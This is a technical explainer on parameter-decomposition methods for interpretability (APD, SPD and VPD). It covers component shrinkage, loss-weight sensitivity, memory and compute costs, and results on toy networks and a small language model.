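$$P_{c,l}=\sum_m U_{c,l,m}V_{c,l,m}^\top,\qquad |\lambda_{c,l,m}|\;\to\;\lVert U_{c,l,m}\rVert\,\lVert V_{c,l,m}\rVert$$

The two quantities can differ, since there are many ways to write a matrix as a sum of outer products. For example, this matrix has singular values 3 and 1:

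$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

At $p=1$ the true penalty is 4, but splitting the matrix by columns gives $2\sqrt5\approx4.47$. Giampouras and colleagues proved that no split gives a penalty below the true one, and that the split along the singular directions equals it. Training can therefore lower the loss by turning the vectors towards the singular directions, without computing those directions.

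They also showed that, under mild conditions, this change of variables does not create spurious local minima. Their result is for a loss on a single matrix with a constant penalty. It may not carry over to APD, which trains many matrices together and penalizes only the selected components.

### Why the components come out too short

A simplified example shows how the penalty causes shrinkage. Suppose a component already points in exactly the right direction, and training only has to find its length $s$. The correct length is 1, and the loss is the squared error plus a penalty with weight $\lambda$:

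$$(1-s)^2+\lambda s\quad\text{is smallest at}\quad s=1-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, an illustrative value not taken from the APD experiments, the length is 0.9. Near the correct length, shortening the component barely increases the squared error but steadily reduces the penalty, so any positive $\lambda$ makes the component too short. At $\lambda=0.2$, shortening it by 1% from the correct length adds 0.0001 to the error and takes 0.002 off the penalty.

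The same pressure also removes unnecessary directions. A direction with correct length $a$ ends up with length $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.2$, a faint direction of length 0.05 disappears, as it should, but every useful direction also loses 0.1. A smaller $p$ reduces this shrinkage. The length in the example rises to 0.909 at $p=0.9$ and 0.949 at $p=0.5$. Counting ranks exactly would not shorten the component.

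In the toy models of superposition, Braun and colleagues found that the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were on average too short, by about 11% with 5 features and 6.5% with 40 (length ratios of 0.893 and 0.935). They compare this to the shrinkage seen in sparse autoencoders.

The components nevertheless added up to the target's weights, so the missing length must have been in other components. To include this in the example, suppose that a second component holds an amount $r$ of the same mechanism, and that APD does not select it on these inputs. The loss then has a faithfulness term, a minimality term and a penalty on the selected component:

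$$(1-s-r)^2+(1-s)^2+\lambda s$$

If $r$ is fixed at zero, both squared terms limit shrinkage, and with $\lambda=0.2$ the length is 0.95. If $r$ is free, it grows to make up the difference, the faithfulness term falls to zero, and the length drops to 0.9. The second component then contains a tenth of a mechanism that it plays no part in.

Shrinkage matters little to a researcher who only wants the directions. But subtracting a shrunken component to delete a mechanism from the network would leave some of the mechanism behind.

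### Several explanations for the same shortfall

Braun and colleagues speculate that shrinkage comes from a forced trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses, much as in the example. For the superposition models, they also suspect interference, where the target model's output can contain faint traces of other features when only one is active. The minimality loss rewards the selected component for reproducing these traces, so the component learns small amounts of other mechanisms.

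The simplicity penalty hardly discourages a component from weakly reading a second feature. If a component reads one feature at strength 1 and another at strength 0.1, and writes both in the same direction, it still has rank one, and its singular value only rises from 1 to about 1.005.

Interference would explain why shrinkage was worse in the smaller model, where five features share two dimensions. However, the two runs also used different loss weights and values of $p$ and $k$, so the comparison is weak evidence for interference as the cause.

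For the network with 100 functions, the researchers attribute much of the shrinkage to batch top-k, which often selected more components than there were active features and so let several components share one mechanism. Such a surplus can't explain the superposition results, because there APD selected fewer components per batch than the average number of active features. It selected 432 against an average of 512 in the smaller model, and 2,048 against 4,096 in the larger one.

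*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the shrinkage of APD's components to the simplicity penalty. Components that have the right directions but are too short no longer sum to the target's weights, so other components have to compensate. The paper therefore describes APD's faithfulness and simplicity losses as "in tension". Its own method doesn't penalize singular values, and its components had almost exactly the right lengths. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new method also changed how components are scored and selected.

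These causes can operate together. Continuing to train a finished APD decomposition with the simplicity weight set to zero could help to separate them. If the penalty caused the shrinkage, the components should grow back to their full length. If two components share a mechanism because APD selects both of them, they already produce the right output together, so further training should not change them. Neither paper describes such a test.

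### Five networks and five sets of weights

The balance between the losses differed a lot from one target network to the next:

| Target network | Faithfulness | Minimality | Simplicity | $p$ | Simplicity ÷ minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Superposition, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
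| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Hand-coded network, 4 functions | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two networks with 100 functions also had a fourth loss, with weight 1, for matching the hidden activations. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change which decomposition has the lowest loss, so only their ratios matter. The ratio of the simplicity weight to the minimality weight varies by a factor of 14, and the ratio of the simplicity weight to the faithfulness weight by a factor of about 70.

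The rows are hard to compare directly, partly because the networks have different numbers of weights and outputs. The APD paper also defines the faithfulness loss as a mean over all weights in its main text but as a sum in its appendix. For the one-layer network, which has 100,000 weights to decompose, the two definitions differ by a factor of 100,000.

Braun and colleagues considered these weights more influential than $k$, and thought $p$ usually made little difference. The small effect of $p$ is plausible because they only used values close to 1. In the example above, changing $p$ from 1 to 0.9 changed the length by less than 0.01.

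The table lists weights that worked, but it doesn't show that each network needed its own, because many of the differences between them did not come from rigorous tests. The researchers expected more uniform settings to do about as well.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* makes the more pessimistic claim that APD recovers the correct mechanisms only for "a very narrow range of hyperparameters". Both claims could be true if the narrow ranges for different networks overlap.

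If the simplicity weight in APD's loss function is too high, components shrink and weak mechanisms may disappear. If it is too low, little stops APD from combining several mechanisms in one component. The second error would be hard to notice in an unfamiliar network, because a component that combines two mechanisms might look like a single rank-two mechanism.

### A network written by hand

The most difficult case in the APD paper was a network that the researchers wrote by hand instead of training. It computes four functions of a number $x$ between 0 and 5:

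$$F_i(x)=a_i\cos(b_ix+c_i)+d_i\sin(e_ix+f_i)+g_i$$

The coefficients are random but fixed for each function. Besides $x$, the network receives four control bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.05. The output is approximately the sum of the functions whose bits are 1.

Each function has ten ReLU neurons of its own, usually spread at random over two layers. Together they approximate its curve with straight segments. Every neuron reads $x$ and its function's control bit, and all the neurons write to the same output. To see how a control bit can switch a neuron on, consider a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+10\alpha-12)$, where $\alpha$ is the bit. When the bit is 0, the neuron is off for every allowed $x$. When the bit is 1, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, which is flat up to 2 and then rises. (The numbers are made up for illustration.)

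The correct decomposition has four components, each containing the weights of one function's neurons. No neuron serves two functions, so the functions are not in superposition.

This network was still particularly hard for APD to decompose. The run took 200,000 steps with 10,000 inputs each, about 24 times as many inputs as the run on the one-layer network with 100 functions. Minor changes to the settings caused large divergences. Braun and colleagues present one decomposition that they call "cherry-picked" from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions. The result therefore shows that APD can find a roughly correct answer, but not how often it does.

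Even in this run, the decomposition had clear errors. Most of the weights in each component belonged to one function, but some components had nonzero weights where the target network has none. Two components were also missing their output weights in one layer, apparently because other components had absorbed them. The sparse pass still reproduced all four curves almost perfectly, so matching the output closely did not mean that the weights were in the right components.

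The researchers suspect APD had trouble because the network was hand-coded. Sharkey told Filan that the gradients "didn't work especially well" on it for this reason. If so, the failure would be less relevant to trained networks. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by training a network of the same size on the same task.

### Why the penalty favours single layers

Another possible reason for the absorbed output weights, according to the APD paper, is that the simplicity loss penalizes a component too heavily for having weights in an additional layer. Each matrix belongs to a particular layer, so rank can only be defined with reference to layers. APD adds up the penalties for each layer, so the total depends on how the network happens to distribute a computation across layers.

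Suppose that a mechanism uses ten neurons that don't depend on each other's results. If all ten are in one layer, their input weights can form a single rank-one matrix. If five are in each of two layers, the same computation takes two rank-one matrices and the total rank doubles. The practical penalty rises by less, because each of the two matrices is smaller than the original. For neurons of equal importance, divided evenly over $L$ layers, it grows by a factor of $L^{1-p/2}$:

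| Layers | Total rank | Penalty at $p=0.9$ | Penalty at $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.73 |

APD can't avoid this penalty by moving weights to another layer, because the components have to sum to the target's weights, but it can put them in the wrong component. In the hand-coded network, all the neurons write to the same output, so the output weights of two functions in the same layer still form a rank-one matrix when combined. If their lengths are 1 and 0.3, their penalty at $p=1$ is 1.3 in separate components but only 1.04 in the same one. The sparse pass may then need both components to compute the second function. Training could still settle on this arrangement if the simplicity weight is high enough or if APD can select more components than the input otherwise needs.

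Braun and colleagues want a measure that stays the same when a network implements the same algorithm with a different arrangement of layers. They tentatively suggest a variation of the weight-refined local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, which studies how far a network's weights can change without affecting what it does. Sharkey also told Filan that the team was open to measures that don't privilege layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* does not solve the problem and acknowledges that its penalty also favours mechanisms within a single layer.

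### Does the sensitivity fade in larger networks?

Braun and colleagues blamed part of the sensitivity on interference in small networks and hoped it would fade in larger ones. Sharkey argued to Filan that learned vectors in two dimensions have to move past each other to reach their places and often get in each other's way, while in more dimensions they have room to go around. He added that the model with 40 features in ten dimensions was easier to tune but "still pretty hard".

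*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* later reported that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was sensitive to settings. The three-layer network in that paper differed from the earlier ones mainly in depth, with 51 neurons instead of 50 and 102 features instead of 100. APD's results had already been less clean with two layers than with one.

These findings are compatible if APD gets easier to tune as layers get wider but harder as networks get deeper. The growing penalty for spreading a mechanism over several layers may contribute to the difficulty with depth, although no experiment has tested this. APD was also extremely sensitive in the hand-coded network, where no two functions shared a neuron, which is another reason to doubt that interference is the whole problem.

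Language models are both wider and deeper than these test networks, so the hope was never tested on the networks that mattered most. By the time the second method appeared, its authors had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire. When it announced that method, Goodfire described APD as too sensitive to hyperparameters and too compute-intensive to scale.

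## The cost of full-size components

Each APD component has an entry for every weight in the target network, even if the mechanism it captures occupies a small part of one layer. Decomposing $N$ weights into $C$ components therefore requires storing and training about $C\times N$ numbers, so a hundred components take roughly a hundred times as much memory as the network.

Larger networks probably also contain more mechanisms, so they need more components as well as larger ones. Braun and colleagues think that the number of components, $C$, should in theory stay below the number of weights, $N$. In the very worst case they give, $C$ comes close to $N$ and memory grows as $N^2$, so doubling the size of the network quadruples the memory. Sharkey called $N^2$ a "pessimistic upper bound" in his interview with Filan, and APD's runs used far fewer components than weights. For the one-layer network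 with 100 functions, APD started with 130 components to decompose 100,000 weights.

### Counting the trained values

That network has two weight matrices, each 50 by 1,000. APD stores each component's share of a matrix as a sum of outer products, each formed from a vector of 50 numbers and a vector of 1,000. A share with the full rank of 50 needs 50 outer products, or 50 × 1,050 = 52,500 numbers, slightly more than the 50,000 in the matrix itself. With two matrices and 130 components, APD trains 13.65 million numbers.

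The full rank is an assumption, because Braun and colleagues write that they often permitted components to have full rank but don't give the rank for this run. The table shows how much depends on the rank. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single matrix, and started with 100 for each matrix.

| Decomposition of the one-layer network | Pieces | Numbers per piece | Total | Total ÷ target weights |
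|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD, rank 50 in each matrix | 130 | 105,000 | 13,650,000 | 136.5 |
| APD, rank 10 in each matrix | 130 | 21,000 | 2,730,000 | 27.3 |
| APD, rank one in each matrix | 130 | 2,100 | 273,000 | 2.7 |
| SPD, rank one in a single matrix | 200 | 1,050 | 210,000 | 2.1 |

SPD also trains a small gating network for each subcomponent to predict how far it can be ablated. Each network has 16 hidden neurons and 49 parameters, and together they add 9,800 parameters to the total. Even with these networks, SPD trains about 62 times fewer parameters than APD at full rank.

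Nearly all of that reduction comes from the lower rank. APD restricted to rank one, with 100 components instead of 130, would have exactly as many trainable parameters as SPD's subcomponents. SPD also confines each subcomponent to a single matrix, which starts to matter in deeper networks. Suppose a network has ten matrices, each containing 100 separate mechanisms. SPD needs 1,000 outer products, while APD needs 1,000 components with at least one outer product in each of the ten matrices, or at least 10,000 in total, nine tenths of which should end up as zero.

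The gap is narrower for the two-layer network, where *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* started with 400 subcomponents per matrix. These subcomponents take 1.64 million numbers, and the gating networks add about 78,000. APD's 200 components would take 20.5 million at full rank, only 12 times that total.

None of these totals is large for a modern computer. At four bytes each, 13.65 million numbers take about 55 megabytes. The Adam optimiser that the team used also needs a gradient and two running averages for every number, which brings the total to about 220 megabytes. Memory therefore can't be the reason APD struggled on small networks with more than two layers. But full-size components make APD's sensitivity to settings a bigger problem, because every unsuccessful combination takes another full run.

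### The same arithmetic for a language model

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed has 67 million parameters. To illustrate what APD would need for a model of this size, suppose its parameters are all in 64 matrices of size 1,024 × 1,024, and that 10,000 components are enough. Both the layout and the number of components are made up.

| Form of each piece | Number of pieces | Total numbers | Memory at four bytes each |
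|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size vector | 10,000 | 671 billion | 2.7 terabytes |
| Full rank in every matrix, stored as outer products | 10,000 | 1.34 trillion | 5.4 terabytes |
| Rank one in every matrix | 10,000 | 1.31 billion | 5.2 gigabytes |
| Rank one in a single matrix | 100,000 | 205 million | 0.8 gigabytes |

The last row has more pieces because 10,000 would not be enough. Rebuilding 64 matrices of rank 1,024 takes at least 65,536 rank-one pieces.

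Storing a full-rank square matrix as outer products takes twice as many numbers as storing its entries, so APD's factored form increases memory use here. Even if the components were stored as plain vectors, gradients and the optimiser's running averages would raise the total to about 10.7 terabytes, which would fill 134 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. In the worst case, with as many components as weights, the components alone would take about 18,000 terabytes.

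### One backward pass per output

APD also needs compute for its attribution scores, because it runs one backward pass for each output so that opposite effects on different outputs don't cancel.

In the network with 100 functions, each training step takes 100 backward passes for the attribution scores and one more for the losses. Over the 40,000 steps of the one-layer run, the scores take four million backward passes. Sharkey's summary gives two forward and two backward passes because it counts all the scoring as one backward pass.

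A language model has one output for each entry in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. With 50,000 outputs and one backward pass per output, scoring a single batch would take 83 minutes if each pass takes a tenth of a second, and a run of 40,000 steps would take more than six years. The model also makes a prediction at every position in a text, so scoring components on each position separately would multiply the time again.

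Gradients would then lose their main advantage over direct ablation. Ablating 10,000 components one at a time takes 10,000 forward passes per batch. The scores would need five times as many backward passes, and each backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass.

Braun and colleagues suggest in a footnote that "stochastic sources", a technique from computational physics, could possibly reduce the scoring to one backward pass. They don't work out the details, but the basic idea is to multiply each output by a random sign, $\epsilon_o=\pm1$, before adding the outputs together. If $a_o=\nabla f_o\cdot P_c$ is the estimated effect of a component on output $o$, then

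$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_o\epsilon_o a_o\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_o a_o^2$$

APD's score uses the sum of a component's squared effects on the outputs. For a component with effects of 3 and 1 on two outputs, that sum is $3^2+1^2=10$. A single random draw of signs gives either $(3+1)^2=16$ or $(3-1)^2=4$, which average to 10.

A single draw gives an exact score for a component that affects only one output, but a noisy score for one with many small effects. In the earlier example, one component changes all 100 outputs by 0.1 and another changes a single output by 1, so their true scores are equal. One draw would rank the first component above the second about 27% of the time, and APD could then select the first instead. Averaging several draws reduces this noise, but each extra draw takes another backward pass. Neither the APD paper nor its successor from June 2025 reports a test of the shortcut.

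*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* avoids the problem by not calculating gradient scores. For the one-layer network, its training step takes four forward and three backward passes. This count grows with the number of weight matrices, because one of its losses ablates each matrix separately, but it doesn't depend on the number of outputs.

All these figures are counts and estimates, since neither paper reports run times or memory use. When Filan asked how computationally demanding APD was to run, Sharkey described the copies of the network and the passes in each step but gave no measurements. He said the team first wanted a method that satisfied them on theoretical grounds and planned to make it more efficient afterwards.

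### How the authors defended the cost

Braun and colleagues gave several reasons why APD's compute requirements might be less of an obstacle than they first appear. One was that the alternative, sparse dictionary learning, may require just as much compute. Training a dictionary on one layer takes relatively little, but reverse-engineering a whole network would require a dictionary for every layer and a way to find the connections between them. Researchers also don't know in advance how large the dictionaries should be. They argued that there was "no reason to expect" this approach to take less compute than APD.

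The total size of the components is hard to accept for APD as published. In the hypothetical language model, a dictionary of 32,768 latents for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would have about 67 million numbers, so dictionaries for four layers would have about 268 million. In comparison, 10,000 full-size components would have about 2,500 times as many. Two adjacent dictionaries also have about a billion possible connections, but even counting these, the dictionaries would be far smaller than the components. APD also requires researchers to guess how many components they need.

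The comparison is more reasonable for the "reasonably efficient version of APD" that the authors hoped to develop. In the same example, 100,000 rank-one components together contain 205 million parameters, close to the total for the dictionaries. Which approach would take more compute to train also depends on the number of training steps and the passes in each step.

Braun and colleagues also suggested decomposing one layer at a time. If a network has four layers of equal size, each with a quarter of the mechanisms, APD would need a quarter as many components for a layer, and each would be a quarter as long. Peak memory for the full-size vectors in the example would fall by a factor of 16, from 2.7 terabytes to about 170 gigabytes. But APD could no longer recover mechanisms that span several layers.

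Working on one layer also doesn't reduce the number of backward passes if APD still scores components by their effect on the network's final output. Scoring them by their effect on the layer's own output would take fewer passes in the example, where a layer has 1,024 outputs and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, but more in the network with 100 functions, whose layer writes to 1,000 dimensions.

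Researchers have since taken the layer-by-layer approach with the successor method, SPD, applying it to a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this work but note that no one using SPD had measured how well the output holds up under adversarially chosen ablations. They decomposed all four layers of their own language model, so decomposing a whole network was still feasible at that size.

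Components could be much smaller, and later work supported this reply to the cost problem most clearly. Braun and colleagues pointed to theories of computation in superposition, which suggest that a network can contain many mechanisms that don't interfere with each other only if each has a low rank or occupies few layers, because otherwise they would not all fit into the available weights. If so, most of the numbers in APD's full-size components are unnecessary.

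The one-layer network fits this view. The 100 rank-one pieces that SPD found in the network's input matrix contain 105,000 numbers, about twice the number of weights in the matrix. SPD could also build the rank-50 output matrix from small pieces. Braun and colleagues had already suggested stitching low-rank components together if a mechanism turned out to have a high rank.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* says that APD's full-rank matrices are wasteful if most components have a low rank and occupy only some of the layers. Bushnaq and colleagues also rejected full-size vectors because of the memory they require, and used rank-one subcomponents for the language model.

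Smaller pieces must later be grouped into full mechanisms. On the toy networks, researchers could do this by eye because they knew what to expect. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an explicit clustering method for the language model but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually. When they announced the results, they described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale to models that people care about. That is their own assessment, and even a model with a billion parameters would be about 15 times larger than the one they decomposed.

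## What replaced the method, and why

Five months after APD, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) kept its three aims but changed most of the method. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents instead of training full-size components. It replaces the gradient score with a learned importance value, top-k selection with random partial ablations, and the penalty on singular values with a penalty on importance.

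### Learned importance and random masks

SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance on each input, a number $g$ from 0 to 1 for how much of the subcomponent must remain to preserve the output. A value of 1 means the whole subcomponent is necessary, and 0 means that removing any or all of it preserves the output.

The subcomponent's gating network predicts this number using only the single value that the subcomponent reads from the layer's activations. For example, if a rank-one matrix computes $3x+y$ and writes the result along one direction, its gating network receives 5 when the layer's input is $(1, 2)$.

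SPD then checks the predictions by ablating. It draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

$$m = g+(1-g)\,r$$

At an importance of 0.95, the mask is 0.95 if $r=0$, 0.97 if $r=0.4$ and 1 if $r=1$. This importance means that up to 5% of the subcomponent should be removable, and SPD tests this by removing a random amount up to that limit. At an importance of 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.

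SPD runs the network with all the masked subcomponents and compares the output with the target network's. If this were the only loss, an importance of 1 everywhere would be ideal, because SPD would then ablate nothing. A second loss therefore penalizes importance, summed over all matrices $l$ and subcomponents $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}(x)=\sum_l\sum_c |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

Importances fall until a further drop would increase the output error more than it reduces the penalty. Masking every matrix at once makes the output comparison noisy, so SPD also repeats the comparison with only one matrix masked at a time.

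Random masks bring the strict ablation condition into training, which lets SPD handle some of the small examples where gradient scores fail. One is the network with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1+w_2)$, where one component supplies $w_1 = 1$ and another supplies $w_2 = -2$. Both components have a gradient score of 0. If SPD starts with both importances at 0, the masked output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1-2m_2)$, which is positive whenever $m_1 > 2m_2$. This happens in a quarter of the draws, and training on those draws raises the second component's importance. Once that importance reaches 0.5, the neuron stays off for any value of $m_1$, so the first component's importance can remain at 0.

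The expert with the wrong weights fails the new test too. In the split that had zero loss under APD, the expert $(6,1)$ reproduced the target's output of $6x$, and the remainder $(-4,2)$ made the weights sum to the target's. SPD masks the remainder's two weights separately because they belong to different layers. With an importance of 1 for the expert and 0 for the remainder, the output can be anywhere between $2x$ and $18x$, so the loss is large.

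A subcomponent can have high importance even if the output doesn't depend on it. If two subcomponents each supply $w=6$ to a sigmoid, removing either one leaves the output close to 1. But random masks sometimes shrink both, so at least one needs some importance to limit how far it can be shrunk. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* notes that something similar can happen in networks where other parts compensate after an ablation.

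### Why the pieces keep their length

SPD's subcomponents have rank one by construction, so it needs no penalty on singular values and avoids the shrinkage seen in APD. Its importance penalty can still push an importance from 1 to 0.95, but the importance only sets the mask's minimum value, so the subcomponent itself can stay at full length.

The importance penalty also allows a wider choice of power. Dictionary methods need a power of at most 1, because with a power of 2, splitting a latent with activation 1 into two latents with activation 0.5 would cut the penalty from 1 to 0.5, and training would keep splitting latents. In SPD, splitting a necessary subcomponent produces two necessary subcomponents, each with an importance near 1, so the penalty roughly doubles. SPD used a power of 2 on every network except the smallest superposition models, and Bushnaq and colleagues later described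 optimization as much easier at such values.

### The comparison with APD

On the toy models of superposition, SPD matched the target's columns almost exactly in both direction and length:

| Target network | APD: cosine, length ratio | SPD: cosine, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
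| 5 in 2, with hidden identity | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with hidden identity | Failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

The run on the smallest model started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each learned one feature, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The results on the two original models were consistent across random seeds.

The last two rows come from a harder network that has an identity matrix $I$ in its hidden layer:

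$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x+b)$$

Every input with an active feature needs the identity $I$, as with the rotation Sharkey and Filan discussed. SPD again split $W$ by feature, and it split $I$ into only as many pieces as the hidden layer has dimensions. In total, the smaller model had 7 pieces and the larger one had 50.

The experiment also tests the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, which here would mean giving the identity one piece per feature to make it look sparser. In a pentagon with arrows of length one, five pieces that each pass on one arrow at full strength add up to 2.5 times the identity, which violates faithfulness. Multiplying them all by 0.4 corrects the sum, but each piece then supplies only 40% of its own arrow, so the other pieces must supply the rest. SPD instead found two pieces that are always active, which reproduce the identity with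 fewer active pieces.

To test the method on multiple layers, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* trained a network with 51 neurons, spread evenly over three layers, to compute functions of 102 features. SPD found subcomponents for each of the 102 functions in all three input matrices. It also found 51 subcomponents in the output matrices that were active together, which the researchers interpreted as one component spanning the three layers.

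SPD's results were less tidy on the deeper networks than on the superposition models. They varied with the random seed, possibly because some starting points were unfavourable. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly larger than the target's, and the researchers did not know why.

The researchers had all worked on APD and knew how to tune it. However, they were also presenting its replacement, and the paper lists settings for the SPD runs but not for the APD runs that failed.

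No experiment shows which substitution caused the improvement. The paper offers four hypotheses: SPD has no $k$, its gradients reach every subcomponent, it has no penalty that shrinks the weights, and it measures importance more accurately than gradient scores do. Testing them would require hybrids of the two methods, such as one that uses rank-one pieces and random masks but keeps a fixed number of active pieces. The closest evidence comes from APD's own rank-one variant, which removed most of the partial components in the two-layer network while keeping both the gradient scores and $k$. Smaller pieces therefore probably account for some of the improvement, though this result comes from only one network.

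### What SPD left unsettled

A researcher using SPD no longer chooses $k$ but must choose the weight of the importance penalty. This weight ranged from 0.003 for the smallest superposition model to 0.000005 for the three-layer network. The 600-fold range overstates how sensitive the method is to the weight, because the networks differed in size and the power $p$ also varied. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calls the penalty weight "much more forgiving" than $k$, but Bushnaq and colleagues, who set the same weight for a language model, list it among the most sensitive settings.

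For networks with unknown mechanisms, the SPD paper suggests inserting an identity matrix and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank mechanism. It also suggests looking for importances that reach 1 on most inputs, since their absence suggests the penalty is too strong.

Part of the apparent sensitivity came from a flaw in the method. To keep gradients from vanishing, SPD let importances fall slightly below zero, so a mask could occasionally be negative and reverse a subcomponent's effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this made training unstable. Once they prevented negative masks, a strong penalty mostly no longer split the output matrix of the 100-function network into spurious pieces. This weakens the argument that APD's similar error came from too small a $k$, because the argument relied partly on SPD's behavior under a strong penalty.

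SPD's subcomponents also need to be grouped afterwards, and its penalty still favours mechanisms contained in a single layer. A mechanism in one matrix can be represented by one subcomponent with an importance of 1, while the same mechanism spread over three layers needs at least three subcomponents, each of which is penalised.

### From random to adversarial ablations

The second successor is adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. Bushnaq and colleagues developed it after SPD had problems on language models.

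Random masks show how a decomposition performs on average, but the strict condition covers every permitted combination of masks. If 1,000 subcomponents are unimportant for some word in a text, their random masks average about 0.5, and this average almost never falls below 0.47. SPD would therefore almost never test removing nearly all of them, or removing only those that push the output in one direction.

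Bushnaq and colleagues found that when decompositions were trained only on random masks, an optimizer could make the predictions worse than random by changing only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. In a comparison of two otherwise identical runs, adding the adversarial loss helped most when $r$ was small, which is when the masks remove most of the unimportant weights.

VPD keeps the mask formula but has an optimizer choose some of the values of $r$:

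1. It runs the masked network and calculates how far the output is from the target's.
2. It finds how each $r$ would have to change to make the error larger.
3. It moves the values that way and resets any that leave the range from 0 to 1.
4. It trains the subcomponents and importances to reduce the error under the resulting masks.

Finding the worst masks from scratch for every batch would take too much compute. VPD instead carries the values of $r$ from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. It also uses random masks, partly because training can stall early without them.

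An unrestricted adversary would be too strict. If 100 inactive mechanisms each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, the noise cancels when all are present. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the negative half shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want that shift to make all 100 mechanisms count as important.

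The adversary is meant to find faults that affect many inputs, so during evaluation it must use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch. The reason given is that someone who edits a model to remove knowledge of biology would choose subcomponents for their role in biology, and that choice is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text.

### Remainders and overloaded pieces

VPD also changes how the pieces add up. For every weight matrix, it defines a remainder containing whatever the subcomponents leave out:

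$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top$$

Here $U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top$ is subcomponent $c$ of matrix $l$. With the remainder included, the sum is exact from the start of training. The remainder could hide important computation, as it did in the expert example, so VPD fixes its importance at 0. This lets the random and adversarial masks remove any amount of it on any input. An extra penalty keeps the remainder small.

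Another new loss deals with rank-one pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent is important on 512 words in a batch, 256 for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the ordinary importance penalty unchanged, because the total is still 512. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use:

$$n\log_2(1+n)$$

For importances of 0 or 1, $n$ is the number of words on which a subcomponent is important. Splitting the combined piece into two lowers the penalty from about 4,609 to a total of about 4,099.

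VPD replaces SPD's separate gating networks with one large network that reads activations from every layer. This addresses a concern raised in the SPD paper that a subcomponent's importance may depend on what later layers do. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, the gating network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model it helps decompose. The subcomponents, which replaced full-size components, have about 121 million, so most of the method's parameters are now used to predict importance.

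### What VPD found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 matrices in the attention and neuron layers of their 67-million-parameter model, which hold about 28 million weights. They left out the matrices that translate between words and activations. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use, had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

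The table shows how well the model predicted text under different ablations, all of which left out the remainders. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the target model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
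| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| All, with importances as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

The second row shows that the remainders matter little. The fourth row is a weaker result, because removing all the subcomponents with an importance of 0 should make no difference, but it clearly hurts performance. The researchers compare their results favourably with the GPT-4 dictionary that recovered a tenth of the training compute, since that dictionary replaced only one layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

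Adversarial tests were harsher. The researchers measured the divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary spent 20 steps searching for masks that increased it, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every entry in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so the strongest attack made the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not as robust as they would like, though they don't want complete robustness either.

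The strict condition made a large difference to the researchers' explanations of single predictions. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers fitted new importances to find the subcomponents behind this prediction. Without random or adversarial masks, they found only six, which formed two neat pathways. One carried information about femaleness from "princess", and the other responded to the verb. With only those six active, the probability rose to 0.895, but adversarial masks on the others lowered it to less than 0.0005.

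When the search included adversarial masks, the explanation grew from six subcomponents to 150, and the probability of "her" under attack was 0.443. The original six had been enough to produce "her" but not to suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. The researchers suspect that many published circuits, found without adversarial tests, are incomplete in the same way.

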